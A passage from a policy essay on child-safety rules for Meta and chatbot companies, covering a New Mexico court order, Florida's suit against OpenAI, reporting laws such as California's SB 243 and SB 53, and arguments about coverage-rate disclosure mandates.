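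The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Teenagers will need a parent's permission to change their main safety settings. Meta's chatbots may not have romantic or sexual conversations with minors. The judge refused the state's request for a monitor because the proposed standards were too vague, and said he wanted objective requirements.

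Most of those requirements concern whether a protection exists. Meta has to report its progress to the court twice a year, but it doesn't have to report how many teenagers each protection covers. The main exception is that Meta must report its detection rate for new child-abuse images and improve it by at least 5% over five years. From a starting rate of 60%, that could mean reaching 63% or 65%, depending on whether the 5% is relative. The order also doesn't specify how Meta should estimate the number of images it fails to detect, and without that number nobody can calculate the rate.

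Meta has said it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period stops running during the appeal, so teenagers in New Mexico may wait a long time for these protections.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. A complaint is one side's account, so the suit isn't evidence that OpenAI misled anyone. The original complaint also can't have been about the advertising for ChatGPT for Teens, which launched two months later.

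To win on an omission, Florida would have to identify a claim, show what reasonable users or parents understood by it, and show that the missing fact mattered to them. Even if Florida loses, the suit could produce coverage figures. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the states' case against Meta relied heavily on internal research they obtained through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. If Florida's case reaches discovery, the state could ask how many ChatGPT accounts are linked to a parent's.

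### What reporting laws ask for

Lawsuits reveal figures years late, and only for the companies sued. Reporting laws can produce them regularly, but most don't require a rate.

| Duty | What the company reports | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Crisis referrals by companion chatbots each year, and procedures for handling suicidal thoughts | Count | In force since January 2026; first reports due July 2027 |
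| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and risk reports for the most capable models | Existence | In force since January 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Safeguards against severe risks, with evidence that they are adequate | Existence, with test results | Voluntary; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |
| Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Answers to the regulator's questions | Whatever it asks for | In force; companies must answer |

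SB 243 comes closest to the subject of parental alerts, but its main figure is a bare count. The number of referrals depends on three things:

referrals = (conversations that warranted one × share that got one) + needless referrals

Suppose 20,000 conversations with a chatbot warranted a referral last year. The chatbot referred the user in 40% of these and made 2,000 needless referrals, for a total of 10,000. This year, 40,000 conversations warranted a referral. The chatbot referred the user in only 30% of these and made 3,000 needless referrals, for a total of 15,000. A teenager in crisis is now less likely to get a referral, but the published total has risen by half, which looks like progress. A falling total would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that fewer users were in distress or that the detector had got worse.

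California could fix most of this by also requiring companies to estimate how many conversations warranted a referral. They should be able to do so, because the law already requires them to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts among users. The estimate would be rough, but even a wide range would let readers tell a 10% referral rate from an 80% one.

SB 53 forbids developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It therefore doesn't cover a misleading claim about parental alerts, but it could cover one about a bioweapon filter. Anthropic's February 2026 report, which didn't mention its unfiltered contractor platforms, shows how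 hard such a case could be to make. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an honest mistake about a filter's scope would probably qualify.

The European code also focuses on severe risks, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, and they keep a list of the channels they use to distribute a model. That list could help a regulator estimate *s*, but the code doesn't require the share of use on each channel.

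Australia's system is the most flexible. The eSafety Commissioner can send a company specific questions, fine it for not answering, and publish the replies. In 2022 the replies showed that Snap typically took four minutes to respond to users' reports of child sexual exploitation, while Microsoft took two days on average. In October 2025 the Commissioner sent questions to four companies that offer AI companions. The Commissioner could also ask a chatbot company how many of its teenage users have a linked parent account. But the regulator has to think of the right question, and if the question doesn't specify a denominator, the company can choose one that makes its figures look better.

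### The case against more mandates

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, notes that US states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills and warns that conflicting rules would make compliance harder without protecting children well. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, but the concern is reasonable. If one state counted users under 18 and another counted those under 16, a company would have to calculate every activation rate twice, and nobody could compare the results.

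This is a better argument for common definitions than for no reporting. Ambrose also favours transparency and wants policymakers to rely more on parental controls instead of age checks and bans. That approach works only if families use the controls, so its supporters have a particular reason to want figures on how many do.

Mandates could also discourage companies from offering tools. If 2% of a product's 2 million teenagers have alerts, the company may drop the feature rather than publish the figure, and 40,000 families would lose it. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by making every large chatbot company report on alerts, whether or not it offers them, so that a company that dropped the feature would have to report 0%.

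The most serious objection is that companies may stop studying their products if the results can be used against them. During the Oakland trial, the states showed messages in which Instagram staff discussed legal advice to limit the data in a presentation to Mosseri because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he hadn't known about the exchange. Platformer also reports that Meta sharply cut its internal research and data sharing after former employee Frances Haugen leaked documents in 2021.

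A duty to measure coverage would partly solve this problem, because companies could no longer avoid bad figures by not collecting them. Lawmakers could also specify that an accurately reported low figure isn't by itself proof of wrongdoing, while leaving companies liable for misleading advertising. Neither measure would protect voluntary research into harms that nobody has thought to ask about, which may be the most valuable research. That is a good reason to limit mandates to a few basic figures.

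In the United States, disclosure mandates also have to survive constitutional challenges. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The court found that those parts probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. The number of linked accounts is a fact about a product, so a law requiring companies to report it should be easier to defend. A requirement to report how many conversations were "harmful" would be more vulnerable, unless the law defined the term narrowly.
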